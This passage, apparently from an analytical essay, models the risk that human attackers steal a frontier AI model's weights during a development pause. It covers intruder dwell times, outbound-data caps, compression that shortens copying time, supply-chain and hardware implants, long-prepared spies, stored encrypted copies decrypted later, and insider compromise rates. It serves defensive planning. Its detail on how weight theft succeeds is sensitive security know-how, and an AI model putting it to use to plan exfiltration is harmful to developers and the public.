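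Outsiders uncovered several of the other cases too. A CISA official told CyberScoop that "none of these victims detected this activity" in the Salt Typhoon campaign. CISA's threat hunters saw the group on federal networks first, and combined what they saw with tips from industry. An agency that can look across many victims has clues that no single victim has, and an AI developer that relies entirely on its own monitoring lacks those clues.

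An agency also doesn't always have to break in itself. Mandiant found that among criminals, the median time between one group breaking in and another taking over the access fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. State hackers may divide the work in a similar way. In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, the industrial security firm Dragos describes a separate group that breaks into utilities and then hands the access over to Volt Typhoon. Someone trying to steal weights can skip the break-in by taking over access that another group already has.

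### Why the overall median misleads

Ransomware attackers, who typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, have to contact the victim, while a spy who has copied a model's weights has no reason to reveal the theft. In 44% of ransomware cases, the attackers gave the first notice of the intrusion. The dwell time in those cases ends on a date the attacker chose, so it is a poor measure of how well defenders find intruders who hide.

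This bias is fairly small. Attackers announced themselves in only 14% of the 2025 cases. Even if every one of those cases was shorter than the median, removing them would raise the median only to the current 57th percentile, which is unlikely to be anywhere near 122 days. Most of the gap probably exists because spies make up a small part of the sample and try much harder to hide. Espionage groups were 16% of the groups Mandiant saw in 2025, double their share in 2024.

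A larger problem is that dwell-time figures cover only the intrusions that somebody discovers. Dragos' chief executive, Rob Lee, told The Record that Volt Typhoon has compromised sites that "we will never find", and The Record adds that US officials consider any count of the victims a likely underestimate. Suppose defenders eventually find 60 of every 100 intrusions, and the median dwell time among those 60 is 14 days. The median for all 100 is then the 50th shortest of the 60, or about 36 days if the intrusions they find have a constant daily chance of discovery. If defenders find fewer than half of all intrusions, the median intrusion is never found, so the median dwell time has no finite value.

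Better detection can raise the published median dwell time. When investigators learn to recognize a backdoor, they find intrusions that began long ago, and each one adds a long dwell time to that year's data. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports Google's warning that companies may keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two more years. Some of the recent rise from 11 to 14 days could therefore come from better detection. Mandiant attributes the rise to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, which is consistent with better detection but doesn't establish it.

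The espionage median of 122 days is a better starting point, but it doesn't show how long the longest intrusions last. Half of the discovered spies stayed longer than that, and the median would be the same whether they stayed five months or five years. If every intruder had the same constant chance of being discovered each day, about one intrusion in eight would last more than a year and only about one in 30,000 would last five years. US agencies have seen five-year footholds at more than one victim, so the daily chance cannot be the same for all intruders. Clumsy intruders get caught early, and those who remain are mostly skilled or well placed, so they are less likely to be discovered on any later day.

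None of these figures comes from an AI developer guarding a held model. Such a company might detect intruders much faster than a small-town utility, since it knows what they are after and can concentrate its monitoring there. But it would face more skilled intruders than most of Mandiant's clients do. Intruders in a top-priority operation could go undetected for well under 122 days or well over 393, and the public evidence does not show which.

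### Intruders who are there on the first day

An intruder may already be inside a developer's network when a pause begins. The average number of intruders inside on any given day is the rate at which they enter multiplied by how long they stay. If a capable group gets in once every three years on average (a rate made up for illustration) and stays 393 days, the average number inside is 393/1,095, or 0.36. The chance that at least one is inside on the first day of the pause is 1 − exp(−0.36), or about 30%. With an average stay of 20 days, which corresponds to a median of 14, the chance would be about 2%.

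If a developer keeps its model weights on isolated servers, most intruders inside its network are still several difficult steps away from them. Dwell time doesn't include the preparation an agency did before it entered the network, which can take years.

A brief hold will often end before anybody finds an intruder who was already in the network. If the median stay is 122 days, 79% of intruders present on the first day of a six-week hold would still be undiscovered at the end, and 92% would be after a 14-day hold. So a developer that gets through a short hold without an alarm has learned very little about whether an intruder was present. Over two years, it has a much better chance of finding out. About 2% of the original intruders would remain undiscovered at the 122-day median, or 16% if the average stay is 393 days, though both percentages are probably too low because a skilled minority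 stays hidden longer. In a coordinated pause, a discovery in month 20 may still come too late for the other parties to do much about the theft.

More time helps the thief as well. Let s be the monthly chance that an intruder completes the theft and d the monthly chance that the developer discovers the intruder first. If both stay constant, the chance that the theft happens within T months is

s/(s + d) × (1 − exp(−(s + d)T))

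The fraction on the left is the chance that, with no time limit, the intruder copies the weights before being found. The part in brackets is the chance that either the theft or the discovery has happened by month T. The table gives the chance of theft at two speeds of discovery, assuming that an intruder who is present on the first day needs six months on average to find and copy the weights.

| Average time to discovery | Theft within 6 weeks | Theft within 24 months |
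|---|---|---|
| 393 days | 20% | 68% |
| Half as long, about 197 days | 19% | 52% |

Finding intruders twice as fast makes almost no difference to the risk during a six-week hold, because most intruders would neither reach the weights nor be found in that time. Over a two-year hold, it lowers the risk by 16 percentage points. A developer planning a short hold would do better to search for intruders before it starts, while continuous searching is worthwhile during a long one.

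The risk from any one intruder levels off over two years, because by then the intruder has usually either stolen the weights or been found. But the total risk keeps growing as new intruders arrive. If one new group gets in every three years on average, there is about a 49% chance that at least one will get in during a 24-month pause.

### Copying time as a limit the developer sets

The thief's speed was a fixed assumption in those calculations, but the developer can partly control it by limiting how much data may leave the servers each day. Copying takes at least as many days as the file size divided by the daily limit. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a model similar to GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion weights, which take up about 3.6 terabytes. If at most 40 gigabytes a day can leave, a full copy takes 90 days.

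Under that cap, a thief who starts copying the weights on the first day of a six-week pause cannot finish before it ends, but in a two-year pause the same thief has time to make eight copies. Making a single copy take the full two years would require a cap of about 4.9 gigabytes a day, roughly eight times tighter. A cap that fully protects the weights during a short pause may therefore do much less during a long one.

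Slowing the copying helps even when the thief can still finish before the hold ends, because it gives the developer more days to notice. If the chance of discovery each day is p, a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues use this formula with a daily chance of 0.1%, which they call highly situational. That rate implies an average of 1,000 days to discovery, longer than the BRICKSTORM average. The table compares it with rates based on Mandiant's figures.

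| Copying time | 0.1% a day (Brown and colleagues) | 393-day average (BRICKSTORM) | 122-day median (espionage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 90 days | 91% | 80% | 60% |
| 730 days | 48% | 16% | 2% |

*Chance that a thief finishes copying before discovery, if the daily chance of discovery is constant.*

The bottom row shows how much a strict cap depends on detection. Where monitoring is poor, a thief still has an almost even chance of copying for two years unnoticed. An intruder who is actively moving data probably has a lower chance than the table suggests, since the Mandiant figures include long periods in which intruders did little. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the way more activity raises the risk of detection.

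The top row matters because Brown and colleagues found that compressing the weights could cut the estimated copying time from months to days. A developer that based its cap on the uncompressed file size would have to tighten it by the same factor to restore the original copying time. The experiments used small models, but the results suggest that larger ones may be easier to compress. If compression methods improve during a long pause, any safety margin based on file size could shrink again.

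A hold allows a much tighter cap on outgoing data than a public service does. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That is 3 terabytes a day, almost the size of the whole model, so a cap high enough to serve them offers little protection by itself. A thousand employees each reading the same amount would need only 30 megabytes a day, and at that rate copying the full uncompressed file would take over 300 years.

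Few developers would use a held model so lightly. If AI agents sent out a thousand times as much text while doing research, the developer would have to allow 30 gigabytes of outgoing data a day, and the time needed to copy the weights would fall to 120 days. The company's internal use of the model may therefore matter as much as whether it has released the model. The developer could instead keep the agents' work on the same isolated servers and export only the results.

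A cap also gives the developer less data to inspect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that ordinary monitoring methods may be infeasible at the traffic volumes in an AI training cluster, and it advises operators to plan for long dwell times. Traffic that leaves the cluster is easier to check, particularly when there is little of it and it should all have the same format. An intruder may therefore be able to explore the cluster for a long time but still run a serious risk of being caught when they start copying the weights out.

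Intruders can start copying a model before the pause begins. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints so they can resume after a failure, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A thief who takes a checkpoint from the last days of training has nearly the finished model, so the cap has to be in place by then and cover the storage where checkpoints are kept.

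Brown and colleagues also examined a defense against a thief who copies the weights in small amounts over many months. The developer keeps changing the stored weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces copied in different weeks do not fit together. If this worked perfectly, the thief would have to copy everything in the interval between two changes, and a longer hold would give no extra time. In their tests, an attacker could easily undo the change for a single layer, although recovering a full model this way looked much harder. The defense might slow a thief down, but a developer could not yet rely on it to make a 90-day cap safe for two years.

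These limits apply only to data that leave over the network. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude a thief with physical access, who could copy the weights onto a drive and carry it out of the building in an afternoon.

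## Spying operations that take years to prepare

Carrying a drive out of a building takes an afternoon, but getting a spy into a position to do it can take years. The lead time of an operation is the time between its start and the first moment it could succeed. Until that moment, the operation adds nothing to the risk of theft. With L for the lead time, h for the monthly hazard afterwards and T for the length of the pause, the chance of success is zero as long as T is shorter than L. After that it is

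1 − exp(−h(T − L))

In an invented example, a spying operation needs 18 months of preparation and then has a 2% chance each month of stealing the weights, until it succeeds. If it starts on the first day of the pause, the chance that it succeeds before the pause ends is zero for a six-week pause, about 11% for a two-year pause and about 57% for a five-year pause. The five-year pause is two and a half times as long as the two-year pause, but it gives the attacker seven times as many months after preparation (42 instead of 6).

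If the chance of theft were a constant 1.4% a month, the cumulative risk would also reach 57% after five years, but it would be 2% after six weeks and 29% after two years.

The two-year figure depends heavily on how long preparation takes, which a defender can only guess. It rises to 21% if preparation takes 12 months and drops to zero if it takes 24. The five-year figure falls only from 62% to 51% over the same range.

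### Operations that begin before the pause

The figure of zero for a six-week pause holds only if the attacker waits for the pause to begin, and an intelligence agency has little reason to wait. An agency that became interested in AI companies when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 has already had four years to prepare. In the table, the 18 months and the 2% stay the same, but the starting date changes.

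| Start of the operation | 6 weeks | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the pause | 0% | 11% | 57% |
| 12 months earlier | 0% | 30% | 66% |
| At least 18 months earlier | 3% | 38% | 70% |
| Unknown, but equally likely at any time in the previous three years | 1.5% | 32% | 67% |

An attacker's early start matters a great deal for a two-year pause but much less for a five-year one, because five years gives even a late starter plenty of time. For a six-week pause, all the risk from this kind of operation comes from attackers who started at least 16 months before the pause began.

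Attackers and the people who called a pause may not know when it will end. If a pause has a constant 5% chance of ending each month, it lasts 20 months on average, and an operation that starts on the first day has about a 12% chance of succeeding before the pause ends. If the pause is instead fixed in advance at 20 months, the chance is 4%. The open-ended pause is riskier because it sometimes lasts for years, and most of a slow operation's chance of success comes from those cases.

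If a government announces a five-year pause, attackers can expect to have enough time to prepare. They can't count on that if it extends the pause a few weeks at a time. An operation that costs $10 million, the top of RAND's budget range for an OC4 attacker, pays off on average during a two-year pause only if the weights are worth more than about $88 million to the thief. Over five years, the threshold is about $18 million. A state would probably value a frontier model at far more than either sum, so cost is unlikely to deter it. Skilled officers are scarcer than money, and an agency is more likely to assign them to a target that will still be there when they are ready.

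### Supply chains

Many versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free compression program. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement in October 2021 and then did useful work for more than two years. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer, who ran XZ as an unpaid hobby, to share control. By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's machines. A developer named Andres Freund discovered it on March 28. By then it had reached test and development versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux.

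The attacker spent almost 28 months preparing a backdoor that lasted 34 days. The lead time needed may have been shorter, since Jia Tan had direct control of the code after 14 months and might have attacked then. The 18 months in the example falls between these two figures, though one case is hardly enough to estimate a typical lead time.

An attacker who had altered a piece of software would still need the developer to install it on the right machines, and would then have to get the model weights out. A developer can refuse nearly all new software during a six-week pause, but not for years, because known flaws accumulate in old software. Each update the developer installs is another chance for compromised software to get in.

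Hardware can carry the same risk for longer. In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) replaced and examined the electronic equipment of the American embassy in Moscow as part of Project Gunman. Maneki (2012) recounts in *Learning from the Enemy* that the search and later inspections found Soviet bugs in 16 typewriters at the embassy and the Leningrad consulate. The first of these typewriters had gone to Moscow in October 1976, but an NSA technician did not find the first bug until July 1984. Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while customs officials had the typewriters.

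The operation ran for those eight years, and the Soviets must have spent additional time developing the device. But they had to do the hardest part only once. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit a bug in half an hour, and the Soviets made five versions, delivering improved ones as late as January 1984. A developer that holds a model for many years will also have to replace equipment, so an attacker who has compromised a supplier may prepare once and get several opportunities.

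American inspectors could have ended the operation much earlier. In 1978 a technician examined typewriters at the embassy but X-rayed only the parts connected to the power supply, and the bugs then ran on batteries. The NSA did not begin to suspect the equipment until August 1983, after an allied country found a Soviet bug in its own embassy. The agency then took 11 months to find the first typewriter bug. It had to make a plan, get the president's approval and ship about ten tons of replacement equipment to Moscow without alerting the Soviets. An AI company could probably move faster, but a six-week hold might still end before the company acted on a similar tip.

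The length of the operation also made the damage hard to assess. The State Department routinely destroyed the relevant records every two years, and its staff changed posts about as often, so the FBI could not work out who had used the bugged typewriters.

### Spies with a borrowed life

Some of the longest known preparations are those of the Soviet and Russian "illegals", intelligence officers who live abroad under false identities without diplomatic protection. An excerpt on Lit Hub from journalist Shaun Walker's book about illegals describes Elena Vavilova and Andrei Bezrukov, who met as students in Siberia in the early 1980s. The KGB, the Soviet security service, trained them for several years to pass as Canadians. They left the Soviet Union in 1987, settled in Toronto, and later moved to Massachusetts when Bezrukov was admitted to Harvard. The FBI arrested them and eight others in June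 2010.

By then they had spent 23 years abroad, apparently achieving little. The FBI, which had pursued the case for over a decade, said the ten never obtained classified documents, according to Eurasia Review's *FBI Releases Videos, Photos Of Russian Spying From Operation Ghost Stories*. Coffee or Die quotes an unnamed agent on the case as saying that the spies would have succeeded "given enough time". That may be true, but the agent had helped to catch them and so had some reason to rate them highly.

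*The Illegals* (2025), a review of Walker's book by the CIA officer Kathy G., is more skeptical. Illegals did very well in the 1930s and 1940s, when they recruited foreign diplomats, but the program now achieves very little for a large investment. One complained in a 2021 text message of having "no real achievements". Several countries arrested more illegals in 2022 and 2023. Kathy G. thinks the program continues partly because its managers hope a single success would justify all of it.

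Placing many officers can be a reasonable way to steal weights even if each is unlikely to succeed, because one success is enough. If 20 officers each have an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. In practice the chances are not independent, because one investigation can expose a whole network. A single FBI investigation caught all ten Russian agents arrested in 2010, so their failure is much weaker evidence about the next network than ten separate failures would be.

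An illegal who began training on the first day of a pause would be of little use unless the pause were very long. After years of preparation, the officer would still have to get one of the few jobs with access to the weights. Approaching someone who already has such a job is usually quicker. In a pause of two or three years, the threat from illegals comes from officers who already have convincing careers in the industry when the pause begins.

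### Copying now and decrypting later

In another kind of slow operation, the thief steals an encrypted copy of the weights, then waits until the key leaks or somebody finds a way to break the encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report an NSA warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. The warning was about sensitive information in general and contained no indication that anyone has collected encrypted model weights.

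A thief might copy the encrypted files from storage or record them as they travel between data centers. Any limit on outgoing data would apply to copying from storage, and compression would barely shrink the files because well-encrypted data look random. Recording a transfer is a bigger problem because the developer itself sends the data at full speed.

A developer cannot update the encryption on a stolen copy of the weights. If it changes its keys or adopts a better method in the third year of a pause, a copy stolen in the first year still has the old protection. The encryption used at the start therefore has to last the longest.

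On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected algorithms and wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. But the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so a transfer that someone recorded years ago has the same weaknesses if it relied on one of the affected methods.

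Outsiders can only guess how soon such a copy could become readable, and Soghoian (2026) summarizes their guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the undisclosed discovery may be a way to attack a common type of encryption without a quantum computer. If he is right, thieves may not have to wait for someone to build a large quantum computer, as people had usually assumed they would.

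The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to resist future quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. A six-week hold that began today could be over before then, and switching will not protect data that somebody has already recorded.

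#### Six weeks and ten years

Encryption that has to last six weeks only needs to resist the methods attackers have now or will get within that time. An assurance that there is no immediate threat is then very useful, and a temporary fix may be enough. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA suggests in its guidance using larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to the new standards.

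Encryption that has to last ten years must also resist mathematical attacks that nobody has discovered yet. If there were a 3% chance each year of somebody finding a practical way to break a given method, the risk would be 0.4% over six weeks and 26% over ten years. The 3% is only an illustration, because cryptographers have no good way to estimate the real figure and AI has made the past a poor guide. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

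The new standards may not last ten years either. On November 30, Anthropic published a separate set of results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Outside cryptographers found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already far out of reach (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). They recommended continuing the move to the new standards, but thought it reasonable to expect a better version of the attack soon. They did not know whether that version would be any closer to practical use.

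This uncertainty hardly matters for a six-week hold, but the group's other recommendations are useful for a ten-year one. The group encourages developers to combine methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had a 26% risk of being broken over ten years and the two risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 7%, though one advance in AI could lead to both breaks. The group also recommends designing systems so that a broken method can be replaced quickly, which protects later copies but not earlier ones.

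Cryptography tends to be slow to replace, and Otto notes that systems purchased today may rely on it unchanged for years. Matishak and Martin report that a June executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the transition, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, while Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition. According to Soghoian, NIST has announced that it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older standards.

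Even if a hold lasts only six weeks, the weights may need to stay secret for longer, because they can remain dangerous or valuable after it ends. If rivals keep working, a model from 2026 will probably be obsolete by 2036, and a thief who decrypts a stolen copy that year will gain little. If a coordinated pause keeps everyone near the 2026 level for ten years, the same copy could still be close to the best model in the world. A long coordinated pause therefore requires stronger encryption, partly because slowing everyone down keeps stolen weights useful for longer.

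### How often slow operations fail

These cases might equally suggest that slow operations pose little threat. The XZ backdoor lasted about five weeks, and the illegals arrested in 2010 obtained no classified documents. According to History Today's *‘The Illegals’ by Shaun Waker review*, some illegals could not bear the strain of living a lie, and an academic saw through one man's cover because his accent and manner were so Russian.

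Operations can also lose their sponsor. Many of the early Soviet illegals escaped detection in the West, but Stalin's government arrested and executed them in the late 1930s. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the weekly radio instructions to illegals abroad stopped. But Vavilova and Bezrukov stayed where they were and had resumed serious spying by about the end of the 1990s. A change of government during a ten-year pause might likewise interrupt an operation without ending it.

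The lead-time model can include failure. Let the operation in the example have a 3% chance each month of collapsing for any reason, both during its preparation and afterwards. About 42% of such operations would collapse before they were ready. The chance of theft within T months becomes

exp(−fL) × h/(h + f) × (1 − exp(−(h + f)(T − L)))

where f is the monthly chance of collapse. The first factor is the chance of surviving the preparation, and the rest is the race between theft and discovery that applies to any intruder, starting at month L.

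| Operations that start on the first day | Theft within 24 months | Theft within 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| One that cannot collapse | 11% | 57% |
| One with a 3% monthly chance of collapse | 6% | 20% |
| Three of the second kind, independent of each other | 17% | 50% |

Allowing for failure greatly reduces the five-year risk from a single operation. If the attacker can run three, most of that reduction disappears, and the two-year risk is higher than it was before allowing for failure. Three seems a modest number, since RAND estimates that leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, although few of those would involve years of preparation against one company.

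The 3% is invented, and the historical cases can't be used to measure the real rate. All of them are public because somebody exposed them. The list leaves out spies who got what they wanted undetected and operations that were quietly abandoned, so it could make slow operations look either less or more successful than they are.

Developers can raise the collapse rate. On February 29, 2024, six days after the XZ backdoor was added, a programmer proposed a change to another part of Linux, which would apparently have defeated the backdoor. The change was part of a routine effort to simplify the software, and the programmer seems to have known nothing about the backdoor. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker had seen the change coming and hurried. A developer could cause such disruptions on purpose by changing suppliers, rebuilding systems and moving people between jobs,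 though this might prompt some attackers to strike early.

In the example, one operation poses a 20% risk of theft over five years. Doubling the monthly chance that the operation collapses to 6% lowers that risk to 8%, while halving the hazard of theft after the preparation lowers it only to 12%. Disruption reduces the risk more because it can stop the operation from the first month, while defenses around the weights make no difference until the attacker is ready to use the access.

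## The growing number of people who have had access

Moving people between jobs may disrupt a spy, but it also increases the number of people who have worked close to the weights. Ordinary staff turnover has the same effect. Suppose a developer has 200 sensitive posts and fills 15% of them with new people each year. That adds 30 people a year, so after five years about 350 people have held one of the posts.

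| Length of hold | Original staff still in post | Former staff | Everyone who has held a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 197 | 3 | 203 |
| 2 years | 145 | 60 | 260 |
| 5 years | 89 | 150 | 350 |
| 10 years | 39 | 300 | 500 |

These figures are illustrative, and they assume that newcomers are as likely to leave as anyone else.

How much these people could help a thief depends on their jobs. Some can reach the weights themselves, such as researchers whose accounts can read the files and technicians who handle the drives. Others never open the files but can weaken the protection around them by granting a permission, switching off an alarm or letting a stranger into a data center. Former staff have only what they remember, provided the developer has closed their accounts and taken back their badges. They could still tell an attacker how the network fits together, who approves access requests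 and which of those people are short of money.

During a hold, fewer people need access to the model's weights because it has no customers. However, the number who can weaken the weights' protection may well rise, because that group includes security engineers and guards. The product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security and related teams in the summer of 2026 probably improved its defenses, but some presumably also gained the ability to undermine them.

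The number of former staff grows for as long as the hold lasts. But if half of what a leaver knows goes out of date each year, the 150 people who have left after five years are about as useful to an attacker as 42 who left yesterday. With steady turnover, that figure never rises above about 43. This assumes that the developer keeps changing its systems. If it leaves them unchanged for five years, which is tempting when hardly anyone uses the model, all 150 still have current knowledge.

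### The chance that at least one person is compromised

In the forecast for AI 2027, Dean assumes that about 0.5% of privileged staff at the leading US developer are compromised, meaning they are leaking secrets to a rival state as spies or under coercion. In the forecast, this share rises to a peak of 1% in 2026 as governments take more interest in AI. If a share c of staff is compromised and each person's chance is independent, the probability that at least one of n people is compromised is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

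| Share compromised | 20 people | 100 people | 200 people | 350 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 30% | 63% |
| 0.5% (Dean's starting assumption) | 10% | 39% | 63% | 83% | over 99% |
| 1% (Dean's peak) | 18% | 63% | 87% | 97% | over 99% |

For a developer with 200 posts, the probability that at least one person is compromised is 63% for the staff on the first day of a hold and 83% for everyone who has held a post by the end of five years. The 83% assumes that each person had a 0.5% chance of being compromised at some point while employed. Dean's figure is the share of staff compromised at any one time, so the five-year probability would be higher if people can become compromised while employed.

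A compromised employee does not necessarily steal a model. Dean's privileged staff are those who can see much of the company's most valuable recent research secrets. Those secrets might fit in a few kilobytes, while the weights take up terabytes. If only one in five compromised people managed to get the weights out, the chance of theft by at least one of 200 people would be 18% rather than 63%.

Compromises may also cluster, because a recruited employee can introduce the recruiter to friends. For a given average share of people compromised, clustering lowers the chance that at least one person is compromised, just as it does for break-in attempts that rely on the same hidden flaw.

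### What the Manhattan Project can tell us

Dean assumes the 0.5% figure and supports it only in a parenthetical remark, which says it is roughly consistent with the proportion of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. That would mean about five spies. Historians have identified at least five people inside the project who spied for the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass, and the Army technicians George Koval and Oscar Seborer.

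It is doubtful that all five belong among the 1,000 most important people. If only the two physicists count, the share is 0.2%, and the chance of at least one spy among 200 people falls from 63% to 33%. Dividing the five by the roughly 125,000 people who worked on the project at its peak gives a share of 0.004% and a chance of less than 1% among 200. The larger denominator is surely wrong, since most of those people were construction and factory workers who knew nothing worth stealing. But there is no obvious rule for whom to count, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

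The number of known spies has also risen over time. None of the five had been caught when the war ended. Fuchs began spying in Britain, before he moved to the Los Alamos laboratory in August 1944, and confessed in January 1950, several months after the first Soviet atomic test. The FBI identified Hall in 1950 from decrypted Soviet messages but never charged him. The public learned of his case only in the mid-1990s, and of Seborer's in 2019. An estimate of the share of spies based on the cases known in 1945 would have been far too low, and an estimate for AI companies based on today's known cases could be too low for the same reason.

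The 0.5% figure could be too high or too low, because conditions differed in other ways too. The Soviet Union was an American ally during the war, and communism appealed to a fair number of young scientists, which made recruitment easier than it might be for China or Russia now. But the Army ran Los Alamos as a closed site and censored the mail, which is much stricter security than any AI company has.

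Hall's case also shows that vetting at hiring can miss people who later become spies. Hall arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, aged 18, and offered information to the Soviets that October. A check when he was hired would probably have found no contact with Soviet intelligence, because there had been none. A rule against foreign staff would not have helped much either, since four of the five spies were born in the United States.

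### Leaks as a function of people and time

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, proposed a model that includes both the number of people and the passage of time in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Grimes wanted to know how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. If N people know the secret and each has a chance p of giving it away in any year, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is

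φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − exp(−φt). This is the hazard formula again, with a hazard that depends on the number of people. When p is small, φ is close to Np, so doubling the number of people raises the risk about as much as doubling the time.

Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year, from three secrets that had come out: the US surveillance program PRISM, the Tuskegee study in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The lowest estimate was about 4 in a million, which Grimes used deliberately to give conspiracies the best chance of lasting. At that rate, 200 people who guard a secret for five years have a 0.4% chance of exposing it. The FBI case implies a rate about 60 times as high, roughly 1 in 4,000, which raises the five-year chance to 21%.

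Grimes estimated p using only secrets that came out, which tends to make it too high. But for PRISM, p is too low because the model treats about 30,000 NSA employees as sharing the secret, when far fewer knew of it. It's debatable whether the Tuskegee study was a secret at all, since its doctors published results in medical journals. The formula as first published also had a mathematical flaw. When N falls because people leave or die, the calculated chance of exposure by a given date can be lower for later dates, which is impossible for a cumulative probability.

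The biggest difficulty in applying Grimes's work to model weights is that Grimes modeled people exposing wrongdoing to the public, whereas a spy tries to keep a leak secret. Grimes's lowest rate gives each person a 0.002% chance of leaking over five years, about 250 times lower than Dean's 0.5%. The two numbers describe such different behavior that neither is much of a check on the other.

The model is still useful for distinguishing secrets from files. People who leave still know the secret, so N in the example rises from 200 to 350 over the five years. At the FBI rate, that increases the chance of exposure from 21% to about 28%. Weights are different, because no one can memorize terabytes of numbers. Someone who leaves without a copy can pass on research ideas for years, but can only help someone else steal the weights.

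Peter Swire, a law professor who served on President Obama's review group on surveillance, argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that secrets now come out sooner. Intelligence agencies once planned on keeping many of them for 25 years or more. He thought they no longer could, because digital files are easy to copy and spread, and because agencies depend on technical staff and contractors who may not share their culture of secrecy. Swire used "half-life" as an analogy and did not measure one. If the half-life of a secret fell from 25 years to 5, its chance of coming out within six weeks would rise from 0.3% to 1.6%, and its chance of coming out within five years would rise from 13% to 50%.

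Part of this argument also applies to weights. A frontier model now fits on a handheld drive, and many AI researchers come from a culture of open publication. But most people who favor openness would be far more willing to publish their own research than to steal a dangerous model, so the trend probably affects research ideas more than weights.

### Spies who start years into the job

Most of the people in these models start out loyal but may not stay that way. Katherine Herbig has studied this for the US Defense Department. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 people. An earlier edition, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), found that two-thirds of those who began spying after 1990 had volunteered, and that about 80% received no payment. Money had become a less common motive than during the Cold War, and divided loyalties had become more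 common.

People who became spies had worked in sensitive jobs for widely varying lengths of time before they started. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and approached the Soviets in 1979. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst hired in 1979, began passing documents to Israel in 1984. Aldrich Ames had been at the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and he later blamed debts that followed a divorce. These are famous cases in which the spy was caught, so they can't be used to estimate an average. They do show that people can work honestly for several years and then start spying, which is a problem if a pause continues long after the developer last checked its staff's backgrounds.

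The best-documented case at an AI company fits this pattern. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to prosecutors, the thefts began three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting Ding (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The stolen files contained technical documents about the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. No report suggests that the files included weights.

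China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) gives the timeline of Ding's theft from the trial. Ding uploaded over two thousand pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, then downloaded them to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning. By then Ding had also founded a company in China. The theft took 19 months from the first upload to the download, which is longer than many of the pauses that developers have tried or proposed but would fit within a two-year hold.

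In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge let the trade secret counts stand but threw out the espionage counts, because the evidence did not establish that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

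So the case is good evidence that an employee can copy confidential AI material for months, but weaker evidence of state espionage. It suggests that a developer should also worry about employees whom no government has recruited, who may steal because they hope to start a company. Two thousand pages are also far less data than a frontier model, so a limit on outgoing data that would greatly slow the theft of weights would not have stopped Ding.

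### Applicants, approaches and refusals

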